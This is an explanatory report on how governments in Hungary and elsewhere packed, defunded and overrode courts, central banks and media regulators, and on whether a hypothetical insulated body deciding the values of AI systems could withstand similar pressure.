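# Populist and executive attacks on independent institutions, and whether an insulated AI value authority could survive them

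## What insulation from politics consists of, and how it can be attacked

Courts, central banks and many regulators are insulated, meaning that rules shield their decision-makers from direction by elected politicians. A minister cannot order a judge to acquit or tell an independent central bank where to set interest rates, and voters cannot replace the judge or the governor at the next election. Rules can also shield a private body from its owners. Since 2010, governments in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and the United States have removed members of insulated bodies, filled the bodies with allies, cut their funding or pressed them to change their decisions. Only some of the legal protections held.

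That record is relevant to AI. Somebody has to decide how widely used AI systems answer questions on which people disagree morally, and one option is to give the decision to a body insulated from politics, as many countries have done with interest rates. Whether such a body could stay independent once its choices became a political issue depends on what its independence consists of.

### Why states delegate

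Political scientists call these bodies non-majoritarian institutions. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) defines them as governmental entities that hold their own specialised public authority but are neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. Governments commonly create them to make a promise credible, obtain expertise, get detailed rules faster than a legislature can write them, or shift the blame for unpopular decisions.

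Credibility is the main reason for making central banks independent. A government that promises low inflation has a motive to break the promise before an election, when low interest rates would please voters. The public knows this and does not fully believe the promise. It is easier to believe when officials who face no election set interest rates. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story about the limits of such arrangements. Frog puts cookies in a box, ties string around it and sets it on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them, but Toad keeps pointing out that they can still get at the box. Similarly, a legislature that creates an independent bank can abolish it, but the bank's independence makes political interference slower and somewhat more visible to the public.

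Thatcher and Stone Sweet treat a body's discretion as the powers politicians give it minus the controls they keep for steering or reversing its decisions. Fewer controls make the politicians' commitment stronger, but also make the body more likely to do something they dislike. The bodies with the most discretion are what the political scientist Giandomenico Majone calls trustees, which can bind the governments that created them. The EU's Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the EU treaties.

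Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, finds two reasons for citizens to obey in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Under input legitimacy, people accept a decision because it originated with them, and under output legitimacy, they accept it because it serves their common interest. Scharpf places independent courts on the output side, since they protect individuals and minorities from a majority that abuses its power. An insulated body has little input legitimacy beyond the vote that created it, so it relies mostly on output legitimacy, which is secure only while people agree on what a good result is. Scharpf sees this difficulty in Lincoln's wording, which treats "the people" as singular although real populations have conflicting interests.

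### The parts of insulation

Insulation is a set of rules, and a government can attack each one separately. A hypothetical broadcasting regulator with five members can serve as an example.

| Part | What the law gives the regulator | What a hostile government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A cross-party committee names the members | Add seats and fill them with allies (packing), or leave seats empty until the regulator lacks a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs in order to act lawfully |
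| Length of term | Nine years, so that members outlast the government that chose them | Close the regulator and open a new one under another name, which ends every term at once |
| Dismissal | For-cause protection: dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct, never for disagreement | Accuse members of misconduct, or dismiss them anyway and leave them to sue |
| Budget | A levy on broadcasters | Redirect the levy to the treasury and pay out less each year |
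| Jurisdiction | Power to license and fine every broadcaster | Move licensing to a ministry (jurisdiction stripping) |
| Founding law | Amendment only by a two-thirds vote (entrenchment) | Win two-thirds of the seats, or leave the text alone and ignore the regulator's decisions |

The government captures the regulator once its allies hold enough seats, and it can then leave the rules unchanged. Long terms and the two-thirds requirement now protect those allies from the next government.

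Several of these moves need no new legislation. In *Reversing delegation?*, Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022) use "de-delegation" only for formal changes, such as abolishing a body or shrinking its powers. They treat blocked appointments, squeezed budgets, threats and non-compliance as substitutes, which they expect politicians to use more when the founding law is harder to change. One of their cases is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes between states. Its rules were well protected, because WTO members work by consensus and no single government could rewrite them. But filling a seat also required consensus, and the United States blocked appointments as members' terms ran out. An appeal needs three members, and by the end of 2019 only one was left, so the Appellate Body could hear no new cases even though its founding law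 had not changed.

Averages can hide this kind of weakness. Cukierman and colleagues score central bank laws from 0 to 1, and their score for the governor's position is the mean of four items: length of term, who appoints, who can dismiss and on what grounds, and whether the governor may hold another government office. A law that gives the governor a term of more than eight years (1.00) and forbids other offices (1.00), but lets a single minister appoint (0.00) and the executive dismiss at will (0.00), averages 0.50. So does a law that scores 0.50 on every item, with a five-year term and a legislature that both appoints and dismisses. Under the first law, the executive can dismiss the governor at any time and the minister can appoint a replacement, however long the term. The mean is a fair way to compare countries, but the lowest score is probably a better guide to whether a body will survive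 an attack, since the attacker chooses which protection to attack.

Attacks often fail or only partly succeed. A 2022 article by Thatcher and colleagues brought together studies of courts, central banks, regulators and international economic bodies, institutions chosen partly because they had faced severe political criticism. Most had lost little autonomy, and some had gained powers. But the article predates the American dismissals of 2025, and a body can keep all its formal powers while becoming much more obedient in how it uses them.

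### Legal and actual independence

A body's legal independence is the autonomy its statute grants, while its actual independence is how freely it decides in practice. Cukierman and colleagues give two reasons why legal independence is a poor guide to actual independence: no statute covers every contingency, so custom or power politics fills the gaps, and people do not always follow even a clear rule. For example, Argentine law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and from 1950 to 1989 they lasted about a year on average.

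A central bank's actual independence is hard to observe because a minister can press for a rate cut in private. Changes of governor are public, so researchers count those instead. They reason that frequent changes give a government repeated chances to pick someone compliant, and that some of the changes will be dismissals of governors who refused to comply. A governor who expects to leave before the politicians do also has little reason to plan beyond the next election. Since electoral cycles in most countries last at least four years, Cukierman and colleagues put the threshold above which turnover suggests low independence at between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, an average tenure of four to five years.

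Some central banks with similar legal independence differed widely in how often their governors changed. In the 1980s, Turkey's central bank law scored 0.46 for independence and that of the United States 0.48, but Turkey changed governors at a rate of 0.4 a year and the United States at 0.1. Across the full sample of up to 72 countries, stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in industrial countries. In developing countries, governor turnover tracked inflation better than legal independence did.

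Governor turnover remains a rough measure of independence, especially when it is low, because a subservient governor may stay for decades if nobody has a reason to remove him. Central Banking's *Median bank has had four governors in past 20 years*, a trade-press report on 28 central banks in 2022, found that the great majority had had between three and five governors over two decades. That is 0.1 to 0.2 changes a year, at or below the danger line, so turnover can hardly distinguish independent banks from subservient ones within such a group.

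### Populism and executive aggrandisement

Mudde (2021), in *Populism in Europe*, defines populism as a "thin-centred" ideology, a small set of ideas that usually attaches itself to a larger one such as socialism or nativism. It divides society into two homogeneous and hostile groups, the pure people and the corrupt elite, and demands that politics express the general will of the people. On this view, Mudde writes, nothing can stand above the general will, "not even a Supreme Court". The assumption that the people are homogeneous is the most damaging to insulated bodies. If all true members of the people want the same thing, a court has no legitimate minority to protect, and an official who resists the people's chosen leader must be serving somebody else.

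*The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), his earlier statement of the definition, names pluralism and elitism as the two opposites of populism. Pluralists think that society contains many groups with legitimate interests and that politics has to find some settlement among them. Elitists, like populists, see a moral struggle between the people and the elite, but they want the elite to win. Defenders of insulated bodies mostly think of themselves as pluralists, but they can sound a lot like elitists when they explain why experts should decide.

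Most of the data on how populists treat insulated bodies come from central banks. *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024) compared 32 of them using data from 2010 to 2019, and found that political pressure was about twice as common under leaders whose speeches coders had rated as at least somewhat populist. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan followed around 60 countries from 1996 to 2018. When populist rhetoric rose within a country, the legal independence of its central bank tended to fall, by about 4.6 percentage points on one index and 11.7 on another. Early dismissals of governors did not become more common, so counting dismissals alone would miss much of the interference. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that dismissals are visible and can frighten investors, and that a government doesn't need them if its pressure already works. This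 result is a general tendency, and a determined president can still dismiss governors, as happened repeatedly in Turkey from 2019, after their data end.

A strong statute also does not seem to blunt the pressure much. de Haan (2025) reports a study by the economist Carola Binder in which political pressure on central banks was associated with higher inflation, and the degree of legal independence made no statistically significant difference to that association.

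Executive aggrandisement is a practice that leaders can follow without holding populist doctrine, so an independent body that prepares only for populist rhetoric is unprepared for some of its opponents. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the term for elected executives who weaken the checks on their power one at a time and by legal means, so that they can present each change as the product of a democratic mandate. Turkey's constitutional referendum of 2010 gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose government held that referendum, is usually classed as a populist, but Bermeo finds the same conduct in leaders "of varied ideological hues". Abdoulaye Wade in Senegal created a new upper house and filled most of it with his own appointees. Viktor Yanukovych in Ukraine interfered with the courts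 and the police. An executive can also cite constitutional law, as American presidents do when they claim control over every agency that carries out the laws.

Much criticism of independent bodies is neither populism nor aggrandisement. Thatcher and colleagues distinguish politicians who dispute a body's decision from those who dispute its right to decide. A finance minister who calls an interest rate too high is disputing only the decision. The threat to independence comes from disputing the right to decide, although a long series of unwelcome decisions can lead politicians from the first kind of dispute to the second.

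### The majoritarian complaint

The complaint that insulated bodies are unaccountable to voters has merit even when a demagogue makes it. Their decisions have winners and losers, even though officials describe them as technical. A higher interest rate helps savers and hurts people with mortgages. Energy regulators set prices that households pay, and human rights courts rule on what governments may do. The losers cannot vote out the person who made the decision, and often cannot vote out anyone who could overrule that person.

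Mudde, a critic of populism, calls the wider pattern "undemocratic liberalism". He argues that over several decades, mainstream parties in Europe took one issue after another out of electoral competition, either by handing it to courts, expert committees or independent central banks, or by declaring that no alternative existed. Tony Blair told his party in 2005 that people might as well debate whether autumn should follow summer as debate globalisation. The EU's banking union moved responsibility for banking policy from national to European level. The EU approved some of the union's main mechanisms only months before the 2014 European elections, but they did not become an issue in the campaign. Mudde thinks populism grew out of this pattern, and that more rule by experts will not cure it.

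The usual reply is that delegation is itself a democratic act. An elected legislature created the central bank, wrote down its goal and can change the law. Scheurer and colleagues defend independence in this way, as protecting the bank's choice of instruments to pursue a goal set by democratic politics. This is a good reply, but it has two weak points. First, if the law is entrenched so that today's majority cannot change it, it rests on the consent of an earlier majority. Entrenchment then makes the body hard to attack and also makes the complaint against it fair. Second, the reply assumes that elected officials chose the goal, so it fails for a body that chooses goals as well as instruments.

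### The AI value authority

In this report, an AI value authority is a hypothetical insulated body with the power to decide what values widely used AI systems follow on contested questions. Governments could found one by statute or treaty, or AI companies could do so by contract. Like the broadcasting regulator, it would need rules on all six parts of insulation.

Some of an AI value authority's decisions would look technical. Suppose it sets the level of estimated risk above which an AI system must refuse a question about doses of a strong painkiller. Pharmacologists would help choose the number. A lower threshold protects more people who might harm themselves, but it also turns away more nurses, carers and patients in pain who have an ordinary reason to ask. As with an interest rate, specialists can estimate the effects of each setting but cannot say how much harm to one group is worth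 how much inconvenience to another.

Other decisions would be obviously moral. If a terminally ill adult asks an AI system about assisted dying, for example, the system could explain where the practice is lawful and how it works, try to dissuade the person, or decline to discuss it, and the authority would have to decide which. Voters and politicians would notice and care about this decision from the first day, whereas the painkiller rule might go unnoticed for years, until a newspaper linked it to a death. The authority would also have no figure comparable to a central bank's inflation rate to show critics that it had done its job, because they would disagree with it about what counts as a good result.

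## Hungary, 2010–2013: the Constitutional Court, the judiciary and the central bank

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's conservative party Fidesz and its ally KDNP won 262 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament. A constitutional amendment needed the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 258, so the coalition could pass one alone. *Request for the opening of a monitoring procedure in respect of Hungary* (Lundgren and Fischerová, 2013) puts the coalition's share of the popular vote at slightly under 53%. It is a report to the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU.

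A two-thirds rule protects a court or a central bank by forcing the government to seek votes from its opponents. Once a single coalition holds two-thirds of the seats, it can change the constitution about as easily as it can pass an ordinary law. Hungary also had no second chamber that could object. Between May 2010 and the end of 2011, the governing coalition amended the existing constitution 12 times, usually promulgating each amendment within two to four weeks of tabling it. Individual MPs tabled nine of the 12, which exempted those nine from the public consultation that the law required for government bills.

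Under the old constitution, parliament did need a larger majority, four-fifths, to adopt the procedure for preparing a new constitution, which would have given the opposition a say. But a two-thirds majority could amend that rule, and the coalition repealed it on 5 July 2010. Parliament adopted the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, on 18 April 2011, five weeks after MPs had introduced the draft. Fidesz refused the opposition's request for a referendum. The Fundamental Law took effect on 1 January 2012.

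The coalition also used the two-thirds rule to bind its successors. The Fundamental Law assigns about 26 subjects to "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only with the votes of two-thirds of the members present. Some of these subjects, such as the judiciary and elections, had required two-thirds before 2010, but the Fundamental Law added others, including general taxation, pensions and the operation of the central bank. A later government with an ordinary majority would have to keep Fidesz's laws in all these areas, and the officials Fidesz had appointed to long terms.

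### The Constitutional Court

The Constitutional Court, which could annul laws that conflicted with the constitution, was the main check on a single-chamber parliament. The coalition first changed how the court's judges were nominated. Until July 2010, every party in parliament had an equal voice on the nominating committee, so a candidate needed support from several parties. The amendment of 5 July weighted each party's voice by its share of seats. Parliament elected the judges by a two-thirds vote, and the coalition held two-thirds of the seats, so it could now nominate and elect judges without the other parties.

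The Court then lost part of its jurisdiction in a dispute over a tax. In August 2010 the coalition amended the constitution to permit retroactive taxes, and parliament passed a 98% tax on the severance pay of dismissed public officials. The Court annulled the tax on 28 October. On 16 November parliament amended the constitution again, so that the Court could review most tax and budget laws only for violations of a few listed rights: life and human dignity, freedom of thought and religion, data protection, and citizenship. Property rights and equal treatment were not on the list. Parliament passed the retroactive tax again, but on 10 May 2011 the Court used its remaining jurisdiction to annul it a second time, on the ground of human dignity. The Fundamental Law kept the restriction for as long as state debt exceeded half of GDP, and parliament later extended it to apply even after debt fell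 below that level.

Petitioners also asked the Court to strike down the amendments themselves. In July 2011 it held that it could check only whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) describes the ruling as a warning because the judges, though they declined to act, wrote at length about the danger of abusing the amendment power.

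By then the coalition had begun packing the Court. The Fundamental Law raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 with effect from January 2012, but an amendment of 14 June 2011 brought the increase forward to September. On 27 June, parliament elected five new judges, one of them a sitting Fidesz MP who had helped propose that amendment. Parliament also took over electing the Court's president, whom the judges had previously elected from among themselves.

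Packing the Court took time to affect its rulings. Lundgren and Fischerová found that most contested decisions went against the government by ten votes to five, and that the five dissenters were very often the judges the coalition had elected. Lundgren and Fischerová had heard no criticism of the Court's independence up to that point, but they expected the coalition's choices to hold eight of the 15 seats by March 2013 as more judges' terms expired.

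A cardinal law of November 2011 gave Constitutional Court judges a single term of 12 years in place of nine. Lundgren and Fischerová welcomed the ban on re-election, which removes a judge's motive to please the politicians who could renew the appointment. But a 12-year term keeps a party's chosen judges in office through three parliaments. Hungary also dropped the age limit of 70 for these judges. Gizińska (2026) reports in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* that the government that took office in 2026 restored the limit, ending the terms of four judges, including the Court's president.

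The same cardinal law changed who could bring a case. Before 2012, anyone could ask the Court to review a law, whether or not it affected them. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, did not object to the end of this right, which few European countries grant and which can overload a court. People directly affected by a law could still complain, but any other request now had to come from the government, a quarter of MPs (97) or the ombudsman. The Socialists and the left-liberal LMP had 75 seats, so they could reach 97 only with Jobbik, a right-wing party with 47. In practice the ombudsman made most of the requests, with more than 25 for review of cardinal laws. The previous parliament had elected him in 2007 with cross-party support, and his term was due to end in September 2013.

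On 28 December 2012, in one of its largest rulings against the coalition, the Court annulled most of the Transitional Provisions. Parliament had passed these a year earlier, separately from the Fundamental Law, and declared them part of it. Despite their name, many were meant to be permanent. The Court could not have reviewed their content if they had been part of the constitution, but it refused to treat parliament's declaration as decisive. Parliament responded with the Fourth Amendment, adopted on 11 March 2013, which wrote most of the annulled provisions into the constitution and overrode several other rulings in the same way.

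| Date of ruling | What the Court annulled | What the Fourth Amendment did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2012 | Provisions that made living in public places an offence | Allowed lawmakers to make it an offence again |
| 20 December 2012 | A narrow legal definition of the family | Named marriage and the relationship between parents and children as the basis of family ties |
| 7 January 2013 | Restrictions on campaign publicity | Allowed limits on political advertising |
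| Late February 2013 | Parts of a law under which parliament decided which religious groups counted as churches | Kept the decision with parliament |

The coalition did not override every defeat. The January ruling also struck down a requirement that voters register in advance, and Hungary's president announced that registration would not take effect before the next election.

Two further clauses of the Fourth Amendment weakened the Court more generally. The first repealed all the Court's rulings from before 1 January 2012. The Court had been relying on those rulings wherever the new constitution said substantially the same as the old one, so the clause took away more than twenty years of precedent. The second limited the Court's review of constitutional amendments to how parliament had adopted them. The coalition could now put any measure beyond review by placing it in the constitution,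 and the judges could not repeat the approach they had used against the Transitional Provisions.

When opponents challenged the Fourth Amendment before the Court, the majority held in May 2013 that the new limit applied even to the amendment that introduced it. Verfassungsblog recounts the dissent of Judge András Bragyova, who argued that the Court should judge the amendment by the constitution in force when parliament adopted it, which did not contain the limit. The Court had also refused to review the content of amendments in 2011, before the coalition's appointees held a majority, so the change in membership may not explain the decision. To side with the dissenters, the Court would have had to go further than it had before, against the new text of the constitution.

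### Judges and the president of the Supreme Court

A government can pack a small court, but it cannot add enough seats to change a judiciary with courts throughout the country, so Hungary's government lowered the retirement age for judges. Judges had been allowed to serve until 70 since 1869. The Fundamental Law and its implementing laws reduced the limit to the general retirement age, then 62, from 1 January 2012. Judges who had already reached that age had to leave by 30 June 2012, and those who reached it during the year by 31 December. Lundgren and Fischerová put the number forced out at around 270 in one passage and over 300 in another. Many of them held senior positions.

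A new National Judicial Office took over the management of the courts at the same time. Parliament elected the office's president by a two-thirds vote for nine years. The law allowed this one person to appoint judges and court presidents, transfer judges without their consent and move cases from one court to another. The coalition's chosen official could therefore fill the vacancies that the retirements created. After talks with the Council of Europe, parliament amended the law on 2 July 2012, two days after the first group of judges had left. The president then needed the consent of the National Judicial Council, a body of judges, to depart from the ranking of candidates for a post.

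The Constitutional Court annulled the retirement rules on 16 July 2012. The judges split seven to seven, and the court president's vote decided the case. The ruling applied retroactively from 1 January, but the retired judges did not return to work. The Constitutional Court held that its ruling could not by itself reinstate anyone the state had already retired, as the European Court of Human Rights explains in *J.B. and Others v. Hungary* (2018). Some of the retired judges went to the labour courts to get their jobs back.

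The Court of Justice of the European Union followed with its judgment in case C-286/12 on 6 November 2012. The European Commission had sued under a directive on equal treatment at work, so the case concerned age discrimination, not judicial independence. Hungary said it wanted a uniform retirement age across the public sector and a more balanced age structure that would open the profession to younger lawyers. The Court, in *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012), accepted both aims as legitimate but found that the law served neither properly.

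On the first aim, the law gave judges no time to prepare for a pension at least 30% below their salary. It also lowered their age limit by eight years at once, when Hungary was about to raise the general retirement age from 62 to 65 gradually over eight years. On the second aim, the judgment was based on the fact that eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013, so young lawyers would find many openings in one year and very few afterwards. A policy meant to balance the ages of judges would have spread the departures out. The sudden departures make more sense as a way to create many vacancies while one coalition controlled appointments, although the judgment does not contain that conclusion.

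Hungary remedied the age discrimination with a slower timetable and some compensation. On 11 March 2013, the day it adopted the Fourth Amendment, parliament passed a law that lowered the mandatory retirement age from 70 to 65 in stages over ten years. The retired judges and prosecutors could return to service with back pay, take a stand-by post with a supplement to their pension, or accept a year's salary. Those who returned could not recover a position as court president or head of division if somebody else now held it, although the government had assured the Court of Justice during the EU case that recruiting replacements would not affect any later reinstatement.

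Of the applicants in *J.B. and Others* who faced this choice, 28 returned to service, 52 took the money and one took a stand-by post. These figures cover only people who had sued in Strasbourg, not all the removed judges. Still, if only about a third of those determined enough to sue returned, the share among the rest was probably not much higher. Although the judges had won in two of the highest courts that could hear their case, most of the government's new appointments to senior posts could stand.

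András Baka lost the presidency of the Supreme Court when the Fundamental Law replaced the court with the Kúria on 1 January 2012. He had spent about 17 years as the Hungarian judge on the European Court of Human Rights before parliament elected him in 2009 to lead the Supreme Court until June 2015. He had criticised the government's judicial reforms and successfully challenged several of its measures before the Constitutional Court. Every other judge of the old court kept a seat, but the Kúria needed a new president with at least five years' service as a judge in Hungary. Years on an international court did not count, so Baka was ineligible. His term ended three and a half years early, as the Hungarian Helsinki Committee notes in *Early removal of Hungarian Supreme Court president violates Convention*.

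Baka could not contest his removal in any Hungarian court, because the constitution itself had ended his term, so he turned to the European Court of Human Rights, where he had once been a judge. In *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016), its Grand Chamber found that Hungary had violated his right of access to a court and his freedom of expression, and awarded him damages. It held that he had a duty as well as a right to comment on reforms of the judiciary, according to *European Court : removal of Hungarian Supreme Court President unlawful*, from the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation. The judgment came on 23 June 2016, a year after his original term would have ended, so he could no longer be reinstated to serve out that term. By then, any judge who had followed the case since 2012 had also seen that public criticism could lead to removal from office.

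### The central bank

The EU intervened earlier over the coalition's plans for the central bank, the Hungarian National Bank. The Transitional Provisions of December 2011 included an article that allowed the bank to merge with the financial supervisory authority. The merged institution would have needed its own head, so the government could have used the merger to remove the governor mid-term, much as it had used the creation of the Kúria to remove Baka. The European Commission threatened to take Hungary to the Court of Justice if it curtailed the bank's independence in any way. Parliament repealed the article on 19 June 2012.

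This concession came before any merger had taken place, whereas the judgment on the retirement age came after the first judges had gone. The Commission also had a firmer legal basis, because it could defend the bank's independence directly, whereas it had relied on age discrimination law to defend the judges. Even so, the government only had to wait for the governor's post to fall vacant. In March 2013 the post went to György Matolcsy, the former economy minister, who had sat with the Fidesz group in parliament since 2006. The Népszava article *Matolcsy már többször keményen összeveszett Orbánnal, aztán jött a végső nagy szakítás* describes him as a key figure in the Orbán government's effort to get free of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), from which Hungary had needed a bailout in 2008.

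The appointment gave the coalition influence over budgets as well as interest rates. Under the Fundamental Law, parliament cannot adopt a budget without the consent of a three-member Budget Council, and the governor is one of the three. Another is the head of the State Audit Office, whom parliament elects by a two-thirds vote for a 12-year term. If parliament has not adopted a budget by the end of March, Hungary's president may dissolve it. The holders of these posts could therefore threaten a future government that lacked two-thirds of the seats.

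Matolcsy stayed until March 2025. One change of governor in 12 years would pass the turnover test that Cukierman and colleagues use, but the government had appointed an ally and had no reason to dismiss him. According to Népszava, the bank and the government worked closely together to stimulate growth, with large amounts of free money for companies close to Fidesz. Matolcsy later became a critic, while his long term still protected him. In December 2022, he attacked the government's economic policy before a parliamentary committee, and his relationship with Orbán did not recover.

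The bank's foundations caused the greatest controversy of his tenure. In March 2014, a year after he took office, the bank moved 266.4 billion forints (about 650 million euros at the 2025 exchange rate) to foundations it had recently set up (Telex, *Hungarian National Bank foundation investigated for malfeasance*, 2025). The money came from the bank's profits, which it could otherwise have paid into the state budget. Péter Róna, then a member of the bank's supervisory board, told Népszava that the board had unanimously warned the government in 2014 that the transfer was legally doubtful (*A felügyelőbizottság már 2014-ben szólt, hogy valami nincs rendben*). Lajos Kósa, a senior Fidesz politician, said that the money had lost its character as public money and that its use was no concern of the public.

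The State Audit Office examined the foundations in 2018 and found them in order, according to Telex's *An inconceivable mistake* (2025). But in March 2025, just after Matolcsy left the bank, the office published a 373-page report on the main foundation and Optima, the company that managed its assets. It estimated that bad or deliberately bad investments had lost at least 150 to 200 billion of roughly 500 billion forints. Optima had placed the assets behind a network of companies and private equity funds so complicated that, in the auditors' view, public wealth could disappear in it. Members of Matolcsy's family and their business circle had made profitable deals with companies in the network. G4Media's *Poliţia ungară investighează o fundaţie educațională din subordinea Băncii Naţionale a Ungariei* describes a separate report that criticised weak controls over the bank's property investments,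 including a renovation of its headquarters that the auditors called wasteful.

The auditors also filed a criminal complaint. In October 2026, prosecutors in that case detained Matolcsy and questioned him as a suspect in a fraud that had caused significant losses. tportal's *Teške malverzacije u Mađarskoj* reports that prosecutors allege a fund represented by Optima signed a sham contract days before his term ended, to keep the assets under the control of people he could influence. He declined to give a statement at the hearing. 24.hu's *MNB-botrány* (2026) reports that he had earlier maintained that the assets still existed and that their market price understated their value as a long-term investment. He also said that the bank had no legal power to interfere with the foundations, because they operated independently.

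No court has ruled on these allegations. The supervisory board raised the alarm at the start, but the authorities did nothing effective for a decade. The audit office was independent by law, and its head's 12-year term should have made it easy to confront a governor, but it did so only after the governor had quarrelled with the prime minister. Meanwhile, the central bank's legal independence had helped to keep the money out of the ordinary budget, where parliament would have had to vote on how to spend it.

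### The government's defence and the Venice Commission's assessment

Fidesz described its 2010 victory as a revolution through the ballot box that gave it a mandate to replace a constitution formally dating from 1949. It argued that parliament, as the supreme constituent power, could adopt any amendment, even one that overruled the Constitutional Court. This argument is serious because a court interprets the constitution and normally has to accept changes that lawmakers properly make to the text. France amended its constitution in 1999 and again in 2008 after its constitutional court had struck down gender quotas.

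Lundgren and Fischerová conceded that the government might be formally correct, but argued that a two-thirds threshold exists to secure wide agreement and that a party which reaches it alone still has a duty to seek that agreement. This explains what was wrong with the process, but no court could enforce such a duty. The French comparison is also limited, because France overrode its court on one subject, while Hungary's Fourth Amendment overrode several recent rulings at once and reduced the power of the court that had issued them.

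The government also told critics that two-thirds laws had existed since 1989 and that the Fundamental Law had reduced their number. It said that the Fourth Amendment mostly moved into the constitution provisions that the Court had annulled on formal grounds, and that this was the only way to comply with the Court. Lundgren and Fischerová disputed the last claim because the Court had left parliament free to regulate the same matters by ordinary means. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) records a further defence, that several clauses merely permitted later laws, which might be milder than the clauses allowed. The Commission instead assessed how much each clause would permit. Three foreign law professors, whose opinion the government itself submitted, found some provisions compatible with European standards and others "of a debatable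 nature".

In March 2012 the Venice Commission concluded that the new system for running the courts was unique in Europe and in many respects contrary to European standards. It also objected that rules written in general terms but aimed at one person, as in Baka's case, were contrary to the rule of law. Its June 2013 opinion on the Fourth Amendment found that the amendment "perpetuates the problematic position of the President of the National Judicial Office", as quoted in the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission opinion critical of Hungary's constitutional changes* (2013), but welcomed the government's readiness to make certain revisions. The Hungarian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Venice Commission modified its draft opinion* stressed that the Commission had softened its draft after hearing the government's explanations.

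The Commission could only advise. The Council of Europe's Secretary General had asked for a delay so that the Commission could study the Fourth Amendment before the vote, but parliament adopted it anyway. Hungary did make changes to the National Judicial Office, the retirement age and the planned merger of the central bank under foreign pressure, but Lundgren and Fischerová judged that most of these changes did not address the fundamental criticisms.

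## Hungary's Media Council and data protection supervisor

Fidesz also took over two smaller regulators, one that licenses broadcasters and one that protects personal data. Parliament set up a new Media Council for broadcasting and elected the party's candidates to nine-year terms. It also abolished the existing data protection office, which ended the office-holder's term.

An AI value authority would probably resemble these regulators more than a central bank, because their decisions concern speech and information. The regulators also had fewer defenders than a central bank. Investors can take fright when a government dismisses a central bank governor, but they lose nothing when a radio station goes off the air. Most citizens have little reason to follow such regulators either. People with mortgages notice a higher interest rate, but hardly anyone can notice an investigation that a data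 protection authority decides not to open. The European Commission won court cases over both regulators, but the judgments came more than two years after the damage in one case and five years after it in the other.

### The Media Council

Before 2010, each party in parliament could nominate members of Hungary's broadcasting regulator. The majority elected that year replaced the regulator with the National Media and Infocommunications Authority (NMHH), which also oversees telecommunications. Two media laws passed in late 2010 set rules for media content and gave a five-member Media Council within the NMHH most of the power to enforce them. The Council awards radio and television frequencies and decides whether to renew a station's contract. It can fine a large broadcaster up to 200 million forints for breaking the content rules, such as those on incitement to hatred or the protection of children.

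Parliament elects the Council's members by a two-thirds vote. Under the 2010 rules, a committee with one member from each parliamentary group nominated the candidates. The committee first had to try for unanimity. If that failed, two-thirds of its votes were enough, with each member's vote weighted by the size of their group. A coalition with two-thirds of the seats could therefore, on its own, nominate and elect every member, as it could with Constitutional Court judges. All five members elected in 2010 were the coalition's candidates. The prime minister chose the head of the NMHH, who automatically became the candidate for president of the Council. Courthouse News reports that critics described the Council, which is supposed to be independent, as stacked with Orbán loyalists.

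András Koltay, a member of the Council from 2010, became head of both bodies in 2021 for a nine-year term. No minister could give him orders, but he had ties to the governing party. 24.hu's *Magyar Péter felmentette az NMHH elnökét* (2026) reports that he also drew an unusually high salary from Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a college linked to the prime minister's political director. He ran its workshop on freedom of speech and was the workshop's only employee, with an annual wage bill of 12 million forints.

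### The KESMA merger

The government sometimes preferred to avoid regulatory review, even with a friendly Media Council. In November 2018, the owners of more than 400 pro-government media outlets gave them to a single foundation, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). Hungary's competition authority would normally have reviewed a merger of this size and asked the Media Council how it would affect media diversity. In December, the government declared by decree that the merger was of national strategic importance, which exempted it from competition review.

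The Council might well have approved the merger, but a review would have required officials to put their reasons in writing, and opponents could have challenged those reasons. The decree also shows that a government can take a single case away from a regulator without changing the regulator's members or general powers.

KESMA's outlets also depended on state money. *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, by the Polish research institute OSW, describes state advertising as part of their financial base, which the government elected in 2026 plans to weaken by ending such advertising.

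### Klubrádió

Klubrádió, a commercial station critical of the government, had broadcast since 1999. In 2014 it signed a seven-year contract with the Media Council for a Budapest frequency, with a possible five-year extension. When the contract ran out, the Council refused the extension because the station had twice broken a duty to report monthly on its broadcasting quotas. Klubrádió had already paid fines for this, but the media law automatically ruled out renewal after any repeated infringement, however minor, even if the station had since corrected it.

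The Council then invited applications for the frequency and declared Klubrádió's application invalid. It cited errors in the programme schedule and the station's negative net worth over the previous five years. The media law also barred stations that had been refused renewal for repeated infringements from applying for temporary rights, so Klubrádió could not stay on the air during the dispute. It lost its frequency in February 2021 and moved online, according to Zaikova's *EU Court finds Hungary unlawfully closed independent radio station "Klubradio"*.

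The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In April 2025 the Court's advocate general, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, concluded that the Media Council had broken EU law, according to MLex's *Hungary illegally denied radio frequency's renewal, EU court opinion says* (2025). The Court upheld most of the Commission's complaints on 26 February 2026 (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-92/23*, 2026). It found automatic refusal disproportionate when infringements were minor, formal and already corrected, and it found the same of rejecting an application over small errors in a schedule. The call for applications had not mentioned net worth. The Council had also missed the six-week deadline for deciding on renewal and had started the tender too late to finish before the station's rights expired. The Court concluded that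 Hungary had violated freedom of expression and information as well as the rules on allocating frequencies.

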